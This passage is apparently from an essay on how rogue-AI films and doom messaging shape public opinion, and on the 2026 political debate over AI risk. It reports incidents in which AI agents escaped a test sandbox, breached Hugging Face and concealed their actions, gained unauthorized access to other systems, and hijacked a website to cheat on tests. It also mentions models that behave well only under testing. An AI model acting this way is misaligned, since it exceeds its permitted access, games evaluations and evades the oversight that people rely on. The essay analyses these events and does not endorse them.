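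The researchers also asked regular viewers how mentally and emotionally immersed they felt while watching. Immersion accounted for almost all of the link between viewing and support for terraforming, but hardly any of the link for mind uploading. However, people who rarely watched science fiction were automatically given an immersion score of zero, so the score partly reflects how often people watch. Following science and technology news predicted support more strongly than watching science fiction did, with each step up in following the news associated with about 0.4 points more support for both technologies.

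As in other surveys of self-reported viewing, respondents may have held these attitudes before they saw the films. Surveys on AI have also produced the opposite pattern. *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása* (Pintér, 2026), a Hungarian review of research on science fiction, describes Liang and Lee's 2015 survey of 1,541 Americans, in which people who watched more science fiction were more afraid of autonomous robots and AI. Both results can be true, since one concerns support and the other fear, and a fan may well find a technology both exciting and alarming. Pintér, who also worked on the Budapest interviews, concludes that science fiction's effect on the public depends heavily on context.

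### Whether talk of doom crowds out present harms

The journal *Nature* and several critics of the AI companies argued in 2023 that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does. An expert whom Chubb and colleagues interviewed had a similar worry about the thought experiments in popular books on superintelligence. The expert said that these are vivid and easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean they describe the greatest risk.

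*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the argument in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 3,000 participants, half of them British, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. The researchers randomly assigned participants to read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a catastrophic threat, its present harms, or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*.

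Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant they would be. The table shows how the headlines about catastrophe changed the ratings. Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses, so the last column gives the result after they corrected for the number of tests.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Significant after correction |
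|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of present harms | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of present harms | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | Narrowly missed |
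| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

Only one of the last seven changes is negative, but all seven should be if doom messages crowded out concern about present harms. The headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe and, if anything, slightly more worried about present harms. Participants in every group also considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

The exception came in the second experiment, where people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms almost half a point lower, perhaps because bias or misinformation seems minor next to extinction. The drop just missed significance after correction, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. However, the third wasn't an exact repeat, because its participants rated every statement in a category, while those in the second rated one chosen at random. The paper's title slightly overstates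 these mixed results. Hoes and Gilardi put it better in the text, where they report no consistent evidence of distraction.

Ratings also let a participant score both extinction and job losses highly, but a newspaper has only one front page and a regulator has limited staff. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of describing AI as human, accepts that the experiments are evidence against a simple form of distraction in individual minds, but leaves open whether funding, expertise and regulators' attention are being diverted. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

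Biden's 2023 order dealt with both present harms and distant risks, but we can't tell from one order how much more attention present harms would have received on their own. Vicsek and Pinter think dramatic, distant risks drew their students' attention away from nearer ones, especially before ChatGPT. But they had asked the students to imagine a very bad future decades away, which would not obviously lead them to mention nearer problems such as biased hiring software.

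Hoes said in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". Announcing the paper on social media, she called these risks "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, welcomed the finding but objected strongly to the phrase. The objection is fair because the phrase treats a prediction as a film genre, though the experiments used headlines about AI, not cinema.

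In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public campaigns. They suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and see no connection with their own lives. After testing messages on 1,063 people, they recommend talking about nearer harms such as unemployment, damaged relationships and poor mental health. Several of the researchers work for organizations that want to mobilize the public, so they were looking for messages that would get people to act. Hoes and Gilardi asked a different question, whether one worry weakens another, so both studies could be right.

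### A packet of articles called "Doomsday"

For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran a longer reading experiment between January and May 2026. They recruited Americans online and had most of them read seven or eight pages about either large language models or recommendation systems, the programs that suggest videos and products. The researchers wrote two versions of each packet, one in which language models "think" and "make decisions", and another with phrases such as "the mechanisms behind them". Another group, which the researchers called the Doomsday condition, read unedited excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other major harms from AI. After the researchers excluded people who failed a reading test, 815 participants remained, 97 of them in the Doomsday group.

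Hou and colleagues found that describing AI in human terms made almost no difference to people's opinions of it. They compared 13 measures, including views on whether people might lose control of AI and who is to blame when it causes harm. The evidence favored no effect on 12 of them and was inconclusive on the other. Young and Carpenter had likewise found that calling weapons "killer robots" did not change people's opinions of them. Hou and colleagues caution that small effects could still build up over years of reading such language.

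The Doomsday articles made readers view AI's effect on society less positively and reduced their confidence that testing could make AI safe. Hou and colleagues report these results as Bayes factors, which measure the strength of the evidence for a change, not its size. The data on society were about 147,000 times as probable if opinions had changed as if they had not, and the data on testing were about 37 times as probable. The researchers found evidence against a real change in views on whether AI would replace human workers.

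The result on testing is less reliable than it looks. The researchers asked everyone one set of questions about testing before the reading and a different set after it, and the Doomsday analysis compared readers only with their own earlier answers. If the second set invited more doubt, confidence would have fallen whatever people had read. The result on society doesn't have this problem, because it rests on a single question about whether AI's effect is positive or negative.

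The articles clearly made readers gloomier about AI. More surprisingly, the experiment was inconclusive on whether they also convinced readers that people might lose control of AI, the danger that most rogue-AI films depict. Here too, the questions asked before and after reading differed, and with only 97 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest change.

### Why an article is not a film

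These experiments are the best recent evidence on messages about AI doom, but their results may not apply to films. Articles present their warnings as true and usually give reasons or name an expert, whereas films are fiction. The Budapest students knew this, and many discounted what they saw because films need drama. They would have had less reason to discount a newspaper report. If this explanation is right, films should change beliefs less than articles do.

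Other differences suggest the opposite. A headline takes seconds to read, whereas a film holds people's attention for two hours with characters, music and images they may remember for decades. Psychologists who study absorption in stories argue that absorbed audiences are less inclined to object. Someone who would dispute an article about a machine that resists shutdown may accept the same idea in HAL's story because the plot requires it.

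Films can also end with the threat resolved. *The Final Reckoning* ends with the Entity locked in a drive, whereas the Doomsday articles called for action against risks that nobody had yet dealt with. A viewer could leave the cinema with a clearer picture of the danger but less worry about it, a possibility that bothered James Barrat before *Age of Ultron* came out. An experiment with headlines can't detect this effect because headlines don't suggest that the problem has been solved.

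Films might also differ from news in how they affect concern about AI's present harms. News about catastrophe usually appears alongside other news about AI, but most of these films leave out biased software and underpaid workers. Hoes and Gilardi's results therefore don't settle whether watching a Terminator film would crowd out concern about such harms, even for an evening.

### The missing experiment

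No published experiment since 2023 appears to have randomly assigned people to watch either a film about a rogue AI or something else. In the closest study Pintér describes, Kumar and Rukmini had 128 engineering students watch films and read an article about people interacting with robots. Afterward, nearly half considered a technological takeover realistic. But the researchers didn't report what the students had believed beforehand, so it is unclear how many would have given the same answer without the films. The article could also have influenced them.

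Experiments with shorter material don't fill the gap. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) used still pictures of menacing film machines. In another experiment, researchers randomly assigned people to watch different parts of "White Christmas" to measure their sympathy for a digital mind that suffers, rather than their fear of one that rebels.

Researchers could run this experiment by repeating Appel and colleagues' study of *Robot and Frank* with a film about a rogue machine, adding questions about loss of control, jobs and bias before and after the screening. They would need far more than the 56 people in that study to detect a modest change. They would also have trouble finding participants who don't already know the story, since even the student in Budapest who had never seen *The Terminator* felt influenced by it. A little-known film would help,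 but the experiment would then measure the effect of one more film rather than the effect of a lifetime of them.

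## Skynet as a political argument and films about real AI companies, 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years. According to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, his posts drew tens of millions of views. Within days, politicians and columnists referred to *The Terminator* when discussing the warning.

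Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Both men said that current models couldn't do it. NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* quotes posts in which Hubinger said he was worried about a superintelligence that emerges once AI systems improve themselves.

The warning followed a summer of real incidents. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes several of them. OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. A Meta model hacked another company after a mistake in a test's setup gave it internet access. LBC's *'They're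 gambling with our lives'* (2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website and used it to help them cheat on tests.

### What Vance ruled out and what he accepted

On September 14, President Trump called concerns about AI's risks a "hoax" and a "SICK conspiracy", Global News reported in *Trump calls recent concerns about AI risks a “hoax”* (2026).

Vice President JD Vance gave a more detailed answer in an interview the same day, summarized in Romanian by Arvinte (2026) in *Vance pune capăt nebuniei cu „AI care va distruge omenirea”*. Vance saw no evidence that AI would destroy human life as Skynet does. He was much more concerned about a slow loss of privacy, and also mentioned surveillance and economic inequality. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had asked for stricter government oversight, and Vance suspected them of wanting rules that would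 protect them from antitrust law. He called their request a "Trojan horse" (Sunil, 2026, *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*).

Vance returned to the subject at the end of September, after a White House meeting with technology executives. According to the news agency IANS, he said that a lot of Americans think of Skynet when they think of AI. They expect terminators to take over the nuclear weapons and robots to run around killing people, he said, and "that's just not gonna happen."

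Vance did accept other dangers. He called hacking the most obvious harmful use of the leading models so far, and said the best response was to give companies better tools to defend their systems. He also thought careless developers might build products that hurt people. He wanted to rely first on competition and existing product liability law. If those failed, the government could add further measures. He said careful regulation can make people safer, but warned that a "massive new regulatory regime" could make the problem worse.

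Vance's guess about what Americans think has little support. Fewer than 2% of Brewer and colleagues' respondents in 2020 mentioned the Terminator or Skynet, though the figure may have risen since.

Vance's denial is also much narrower than it seems. He ruled out a story in which robots seize nuclear weapons and hunt people, which neither Coxon nor Hubinger had predicted. They feared a future system that escapes human control. Such a system might do its damage by hacking, a danger Vance takes seriously. In the remarks IANS quotes, he gives no reason to think that such a system is impossible or that people would keep control of it.

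Product liability works for some of the harms he accepted. If a careless company's AI agent breaks into a hospital's network, the hospital can add up its losses and sue, and the risk of having to pay gives the company a reason to be careful. That deterrent weakens as the possible damage grows beyond what the company owns, because the company can't pay more than that, and nobody would be left to sue after an extinction.

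Competition is a stranger choice of safeguard, because the insiders consider it a cause of the danger. Coxon wrote that Anthropic understands the stakes but is locked in a race because its people believe that nobody else will act responsibly. Competition pushes companies to fix faults that customers notice, such as wrong answers from a chatbot, but customers are unlikely to notice that a model behaves well only during testing. Vance's suspicion of the companies is reasonable, since big firms often benefit from rules that small rivals can't afford to follow, but a danger can be real even if a company has a selfish reason to warn of it.

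Vance still made some frightening comparisons. On September 18, CBN News' *AI Tells Future Self to Break Free from Humans* (2026) reported that he had warned of "Frankenstein". According to *Вэнс*, in the Russian newspaper AiF, he said at Samford University in Alabama in early December that robots would not take every job but could turn Americans into wage slaves in their own country.

### The same film on both sides

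Other people used the films to support the warnings. Two days after Coxon resigned, Cheng (2026) wrote in *‘Will AI Kill Us All?’ Is the Wrong Question to Ask* that *Terminator 2* had "called it" in 1991, but argued that the more useful question was why nobody was overseeing the companies.

On NPR, the host Scott Detrow said he could hardly believe that James Cameron's films from the 1980s and 1990s now felt like important warnings about real life. He didn't think AI was anywhere near seizing nuclear silos, but serious people were describing steps in that direction, and he was amazed that nobody in power was objecting. His colleague Geoff Brumfiel found *Ex Machina* more frightening because viewers realize at the end that they never knew what Ava was thinking. The agents that attacked Hugging Face gave him the same feeling. He said nobody had told them to attack, but that was how they went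 about their task.

The columnist Steven Greenhut used the Terminator story to urge calm in R Street Institute's *Terminators aren't coming for us yet, so chill over AI* (2026). He acknowledged that strange things were happening, citing a British research group's count of 1,664 incidents in 2026 in which people lost control of an AI system. He said it read like the scene just before Skynet becomes self-aware. But he opposed regulation, arguing that governments that struggle even to modernize the computers at the Department of Motor Vehicles could hardly control systems that puzzle their own creators, and that their rules would protect big companies from startups.

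Greenhut also wrote that nobody could pull the plug in *Terminator*, that a system called Legion soon replaced Skynet, and that the film treats the rise of AI as inevitable. These details come from *Terminator 3* and *Terminator: Dark Fate*. In *Terminator 2*, Sarah Connor and Miles Dyson stop the research by destroying it, so the series can be used to support either side of the argument.

Trump's "hoax" remark provoked a blunter use of the comparison. *La apuesta de Trump por la IA inquieta a estadounidenses*, by Golding, quotes an angry X user who said that *Terminator* was no longer science fiction but a documentary series. Golding also asked academics whether the comparison was fair. Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, thought the chance of AI wiping out humanity was very low. He said the way to avoid a Skynet is to keep AI systems from controlling things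 that could hurt people.

### Whether the comparison is evidence

Detrow and the X user treated the resemblance to a film as a reason to act, and Vance treated it as a reason to relax. A film is evidence of danger only if it is more likely to exist in a world where AI will turn on people than in one where it won't. *The Terminator* does not meet that condition, because it was an exciting story in 1984 whatever real AI was going to do, and its makers could not have known how language models would behave 42 years later.

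The dismissal fails for a similar reason. Time travel and metal skeletons make the exact events of *The Terminator* extremely unlikely, but ruling out those events hardly changes the odds of the danger that Coxon described. Greenhut's best point is about regulators' incompetence, not the odds. But if they are too incompetent to control dangerous systems, people might reasonably want companies to stop building them, which is the opposite of what he recommends.

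The summer's incidents are better evidence, though experts disagree about what they show. Vishal Misra, a vice dean at Columbia University's engineering school, told Golding that AI models need access, permissions and authority to cause physical harm, which people needn't grant. He blamed the Hugging Face attack on obvious weaknesses in OpenAI's test environment, and said the models had done what they were asked. Brumfiel described the same agents as choosing for themselves how to carry out a task.

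The two descriptions are compatible if OpenAI set the goal and the agents worked out how to reach it. But the attack counts against both Misra's and Hammond's reassurances, because nobody gave the agents access to Hugging Face; they got it by exploiting security flaws. The attack doesn't show that an AI could take over a country, since breaking into one company is a far smaller feat and people discovered the breach.

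The count of 1,664 incidents shows that AI systems often do things their users don't want. It can't be turned into a probability of extinction, because the total also depends on how many people use AI agents and how carefully people look for incidents. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is an informed personal judgment, and Greenhut reasonably wondered how anyone had calculated it.

### The polls and the Sanders–Casar bill

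Polls from this period show broad support for regulation. Golding reports surveys by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation in which 80% of Americans, including 79% of Republicans and 85% of Democrats, favored a federal agency to oversee new AI programs and enforce rules. Overall, 78% supported government regulation of AI programs that make critical decisions.

These figures don't show how many people fear a Skynet. People may want an AI agency because of fake images, unfair hiring software or the Hugging Face attack, or may support regulation because they can't tell what AI will do. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey on AI regulation, has separate questions on whether AI is a risk to society and whether its consequences are predictable.

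Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed much more than an agency. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary of their bill, set out these main provisions:

- Nobody may develop or deploy artificial superintelligence.
- Companies must pause advanced AI development until a new federal body has rules and a review process in place.
- A cabinet-level agency would monitor the most capable systems, oversee the removal of dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands, and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.
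- People who break the law could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty", meaning forced dissolution.
- The United States would seek international agreements to prevent superintelligence everywhere.

The summary's definition of superintelligence covers systems that match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. Some existing models might already qualify. The press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers instead to AI that exceeds people in most domains. Both versions also include any system capable of disempowering humanity. This last criterion sounds like a film plot, but the definition depends on what a system can do, so regulators wouldn't have to prove that it was conscious or hostile.

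The new agency would also resemble the ICN in *Atlas* more than any existing body does, since it could have a machine destroyed. Unlike the ICN, it would act before a disaster and have power over companies.

Neither the summary nor the press release for Sanders and Casar's bill mentions a film. Sanders compared AI development to racing toward a cliff, and Casar warned of "rogue AI". According to MeriTalk, Sanders's office justified the bill with the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. When reporters raised the charge of alarmism, Sanders said that being called alarmist was better than being a father or grandfather "asleep at the wheel", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

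The references to Skynet came mostly from people who opposed new rules, as they had in the 2014 Geneva debate over autonomous weapons. Vance and Greenhut, however, were talking about regulation in general, not this bill. Senator Rand Paul did not cite a film when he blocked a separate Republican proposal to require safety mechanisms in advanced AI. He argued that Congress might set the technology back by decades if it acted before understanding it.

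Coxon's resignation may have helped the bill get attention, but it probably didn't inspire it. MeriTalk dates the bill's introduction to September 3, five days before he resigned, although the sponsors presented it to reporters on September 23. On September 22, Trump told the United Nations that his government would "only encourage superintelligence", but he had just adopted the word as a general name for AI and didn't mean what the sponsors meant by it. The bill had not become law by early December.

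### *Artificial*

Luca Guadagnino's *Artificial*, a drama about OpenAI, premiered at the New York Film Festival on October 5. The film, which has no rogue machine, covers the five days in November 2023 when OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then took him back.

The story begins in 2003, when the young Ilya Sutskever (Yura Borisov) impresses Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto. Sutskever believes artificial general intelligence could transform medicine and science, and he needs only more money and data to build it. He, Altman (Andrew Garfield) and Elon Musk start OpenAI as a nonprofit, which is supposed to keep it honest. According to The Daily Beast's *Trumpy Billionaire Tried to Kill This Movie*, Altman charms Sutskever while gathering power, selling ChatGPT and ignoring warning signs. Infobae's *Andrew Garfield sobre interpretar a Sam Altman en la película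 sobre OpenIA* (2026) adds that the company's models have learned to lie. Sutskever persuades the board to fire Altman, but Microsoft offers Altman a job, hundreds of employees threaten to follow him, and he returns.

Amazon MGM Studios financed *Artificial*, which cost about $40 million, and then gave it up in June. In a statement quoted in ABC Audio's *Andrew Garfield is Sam Altman in ‘Artificial’ teaser trailer* (2026), the company said only that another studio would serve the film better. A few months earlier, Amazon had announced a $50 billion investment in OpenAI. Bogen (2026), in *We saw ‘Artificial’ before everyone else*, says flatly that executives shelved the film because of Amazon's business ties to OpenAI.

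Commercial risk is another possible explanation. Exame's *'Artificial'* (2026) cites a Vulture report that the film had gone over budget, needed reshoots and turned out darker than the script. Netflix, A24 and Focus Features also declined to buy it, and the distributor Neon got the rights without paying anything up front, which suggests that the film looked risky. Amazon's investment gave it an obvious conflict of interest, but no public evidence shows that this conflict determined the decision.

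Neon plans to open *Artificial* in selected American theaters on December 25 and more widely in January. In November, *New 'Artificial' trailer* (Heath, 2026) confirmed the Christmas date. Festival critics were mostly enthusiastic. *NYFF 2026* (Cheshire, 2026) called the film brilliant and scary, and *'Artificial' Is a Hugely Entertaining Movie About Despair for the Future* (Zacharek, 2026) called it despairing but exhilarating. The Daily Beast called the film's criticism of greedy technology leaders too familiar to enlighten anyone.

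Altman, who hadn't seen the film, told Vanity Fair that the filmmakers were trying to make a good movie and might succeed, but that it would not be an accurate portrayal. Garfield prepared by studying Altman's interviews and speeches and never spoke to him.

### *The AI Doc* and its audience

Altman appears as himself in the documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*. Its co-director, Daniel Roher, was about to become a father and wanted to know what kind of world his son would live in. WTOP News' *A group of Oscar winners set out to make the definitive AI* (2026) reports that the filmmakers interviewed more than 40 people. A producer sent over 80 emails to leading figures in 2023 and got six replies. Those six people helped the team reach the executives.

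Besides Altman, the interviewees include Dario and Daniela Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns on technology's harms. Musk agreed to take part but never showed up, and Mark Zuckerberg never answered, according to Screen Anarchy's *The AI Doc* (2026). The film includes both people who expect disaster and people who expect abundance, and Roher ends up with a view between theirs.

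This balance drew complaints. In *The AI Doc explores how we can survive an uncertain AI future*, Engadget wanted more from Timnit Gebru, who appears only briefly. In *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance*, Techdirt accused the film of making the most alarmed interviewees sound more moderate than they are. Both objections point to the film's focus on utopia and extinction, which leaves little time for critics who doubt both.

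Harris hoped the film would do for AI what *An Inconvenient Truth* did for climate change. His organization's page *The AI Doc* offers viewers a discussion guide, a list of policies and a movement to join. The organization announced in *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026) that hundreds of millions of people could now easily see the film. That figure is the potential audience, and no published study appears to have measured whether the film changed anyone's mind.

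The closest evidence comes from a talk and discussion about AI's existential risk at Harvard University. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience's median estimate of the risk from advanced AI, if developed unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. People who knew less about the subject beforehand changed their estimates more. The result suggests that a single event can change people's views, at least for a while. But the audience had chosen to attend and, with a median starting estimate of 50%, was hardly typical. A film on Netflix would reach many viewers with less interest and more distractions.

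Some opponents of regulation assumed that the film was influential. On September 16, the day after it reached Netflix, Becker's *What Are the Odds?* (2026) presented its release as suspiciously close to a "kill switch" bill in the Senate. According to Antena 3's *Un documentar nou pe Netflix arată „care-i faza” cu AI-ul* (2026), the film premiered at Sundance in January, opened in theaters in March and began streaming on Peacock in May. This sequence suggests that the Netflix release was a routine next step in the film's distribution.

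### When the danger is an executive's decision

*Artificial* keeps more of the old plot than its subject suggests. People give somebody power to solve a problem, he escapes their control, and an attempt to remove him fails. Sutskever's vote to fire Altman takes the place of the attempt to disconnect HAL, but employees and investors reverse the firing after five days. The Daily Beast describes Garfield's Altman as a liar who cares only about his own survival and grows less human as his power increases. These traits make him resemble the machines in older films, which had human motives.

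The change makes the danger easier to believe, because viewers already know that ambitious people sometimes mislead their colleagues and don't have to accept that a computer could become conscious. It also suggests different remedies, such as a stronger board, protection for whistleblowers, outside inspectors or binding laws. The experts Chubb and colleagues interviewed had complained that stories about hostile machines hide the people who build them, and *Artificial* puts those people in nearly every scene. Vance's own account of what could go wrong, in which developers are careless about their products, is much closer to this film than to *The Terminator*.

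In a story about real people, unlike one about Skynet, viewers can't easily tell which conversations took place and which the screenwriter, Simon Rich, invented. A persuasive performance could also leave them with a lasting, unfair idea of a living person. Garfield said he felt compassion for Altman but thought the filmmakers' main duty was to shed light on people to whom the public gives so much power. That power is a good reason to examine Altman's conduct, but a drama can't prove what he did.

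Blaming one executive can also make the problem look too easy, because it implies that replacing Altman would remove the danger, much as killing Miles Dyson was supposed to prevent Skynet. Coxon's account suggests it wouldn't, since he thought people at Anthropic understood the stakes better than people at OpenAI but still resigned from Anthropic because it was in the same race. In an October interview on Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026), Harris said the race would change only when competitors fear everyone losing more than they fear losing to each other. Even a company with admirable leaders would need a reliable way to align a superintelligence, and Hubinger says Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for that.

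The Hugging Face attack fits neither kind of story neatly. Netflix released *AI Gone Wild*, a 27-minute documentary about it, on October 12. *New Instadoc Depicts AI Agents’ Unprecedented Hugging Face Cyberattack* (Pozirekides, 2026) reports that hundreds of intruders took about 17,000 actions over two days, and that the agents went to great lengths to hide their activity. OpenAI's staff chose to run the test and built the barriers that failed, so they bear responsibility, but nobody has shown that any of them chose the attack. The agents chose it while trying to cheat on their assigned tasks, and there is no sign that they hated anyone.
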